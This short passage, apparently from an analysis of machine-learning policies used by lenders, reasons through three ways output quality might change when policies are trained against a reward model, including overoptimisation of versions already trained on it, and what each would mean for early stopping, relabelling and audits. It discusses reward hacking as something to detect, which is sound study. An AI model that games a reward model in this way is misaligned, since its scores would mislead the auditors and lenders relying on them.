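If quality rose at first for the modified policies and peaked about where it did for the original, most lenders could reuse the old reward model and stop training early. If quality fell from the first checkpoint, no stopping rule would help, and lenders would need new labels before any training. If it fell only for the two versions already trained against the reward model, an auditor would learn more from a lender's training records than from any test of the reward model's accuracy.
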